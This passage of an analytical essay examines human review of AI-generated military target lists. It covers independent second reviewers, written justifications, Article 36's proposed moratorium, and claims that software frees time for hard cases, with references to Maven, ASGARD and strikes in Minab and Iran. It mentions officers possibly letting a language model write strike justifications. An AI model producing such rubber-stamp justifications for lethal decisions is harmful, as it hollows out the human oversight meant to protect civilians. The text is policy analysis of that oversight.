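### A second reviewer and a written reason

A second reviewer helps most when he doesn't know what the first decided. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people on a list are not fighters, and each reviewer catches 60% of such errors. One reviewer would miss 40. If a second worked independently and either could block a strike, the two would miss only 16. But if both relied on the same outdated record, they would tend to miss the same people, and the number missed could stay close to 40. The building in Minab passed several reviews. So a second reviewer should use different sources, or at least be assigned to argue that the first is wrong.

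Adding another reviewer could even weaken recognition. Each may feel less responsible because the other has also signed, and neither has to learn anything about the target's life. The case of Captain Cowan, the lawyer who advised against the Uruzgan strike, shows that a new reviewer can help, but his doubts were about the evidence of hostility.

Requiring a written reason would make the reviewer judge the individual. "Score of 91" would not count, but "commanded a rocket squad, according to two intercepted calls" would, because someone could check it. An opinion article from Responsible Statecraft goes too far in arguing that an officer who approves the output of an opaque program isn't verifying anything because he cannot know its premises. He could look for separate evidence that the man is a fighter, and the written reason would show whether he had found any.

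Requiring a reason in words would also help with the estimate of civilian deaths. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that software can turn the legal judgement of proportionality into a comparison of numbers, and adds that militaries were already moving that way before they had AI. Under a limit of 15 deaths, an officer could approve a strike because the estimate was 12. He would have to think harder if he had to explain why killing one junior fighter justified 12 expected civilian deaths.

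Officers might paste the same reason into every file or let a language model write it. Auditors could look for repeated wording, but a fluent machine-written reason would be harder to catch. If officers have to record only why a man may be killed, the form will contain only facts against him. If the aim is recognition, they should also have to record who lives with him and what counts against the strike.

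### Article 36's call for a halt

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* argues that such systems can rest on biased data, encourage mass surveillance and treat people "en masse as objects to be processed". The organisation also wants people to have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. Human Rights Watch supports a similar moratorium.

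A halt would be the surest way to end the kind of list review that Israeli officers described. It would probably also shorten the lists, since B. said that Israel did not routinely track junior fighters before the war. Whether it would make attacks more accurate depends on what replaced the software. An army might attack fewer people and study them more carefully, but it could also shell whole districts or let a sergeant choose targets from drone video. Article 36 answers that the software has harmed civilians and that its benefits for them are mostly imagined. That is a fair point about the record so far. Shabibi, for example, found no evidence of less civilian harm in Somalia.

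The halt would not require anyone to look at a target, so it offers only an opportunity for recognition. It also need not rule out all software. Article 36 objects to systems that "generate, identify or recommend" targets, and a program that only warned officers that a building looked like a school would do none of these. Such a program could save lives by stopping strikes, and an officer who ignored its warning would at least do so knowingly.

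### Time for hard cases

The best argument against a halt is that software could give people more time to think. Blanchard and Bruun note that it can spare staff from reviewing material by hand, leaving time for what they call higher-order thinking. Suppose an officer has eight hours to review 100 files, or just under five minutes each. If software reliably picked out 80 easy ones that took a minute each, the officer would have 20 minutes for each of the remaining 20.

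This depends on the software correctly identifying the hard cases. The Minab building would probably have looked easy, because it had been listed as a military site in the official record for years. It also depends on the commander not sending another 400 files. According to GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check them was declining.

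Militaries have mostly advertised speed. Human Rights Watch reports that the British army presented ASGARD, a targeting system it tried out in Estonia in 2025, as a way to double its lethality by cutting hours or days to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that the current systems serve mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

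The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an American general who said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made them safer from Iranian threats. Faster warnings like these can protect the attackers' own side without shortening the examination of the people they attack.

No military appears to have published evidence that its officers now spend longer on hard cases. An army that records when reviewers open and close each file could easily test this. Independent experts could rate a sample of files for difficulty, and the army could then compare review times and rejections before and after it introduced the software. The claim would hold if officers spent longer on the hard files and caught more errors in them. To learn anything about recognition, the army would also have to ask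 officers what they remembered about the people in those files.
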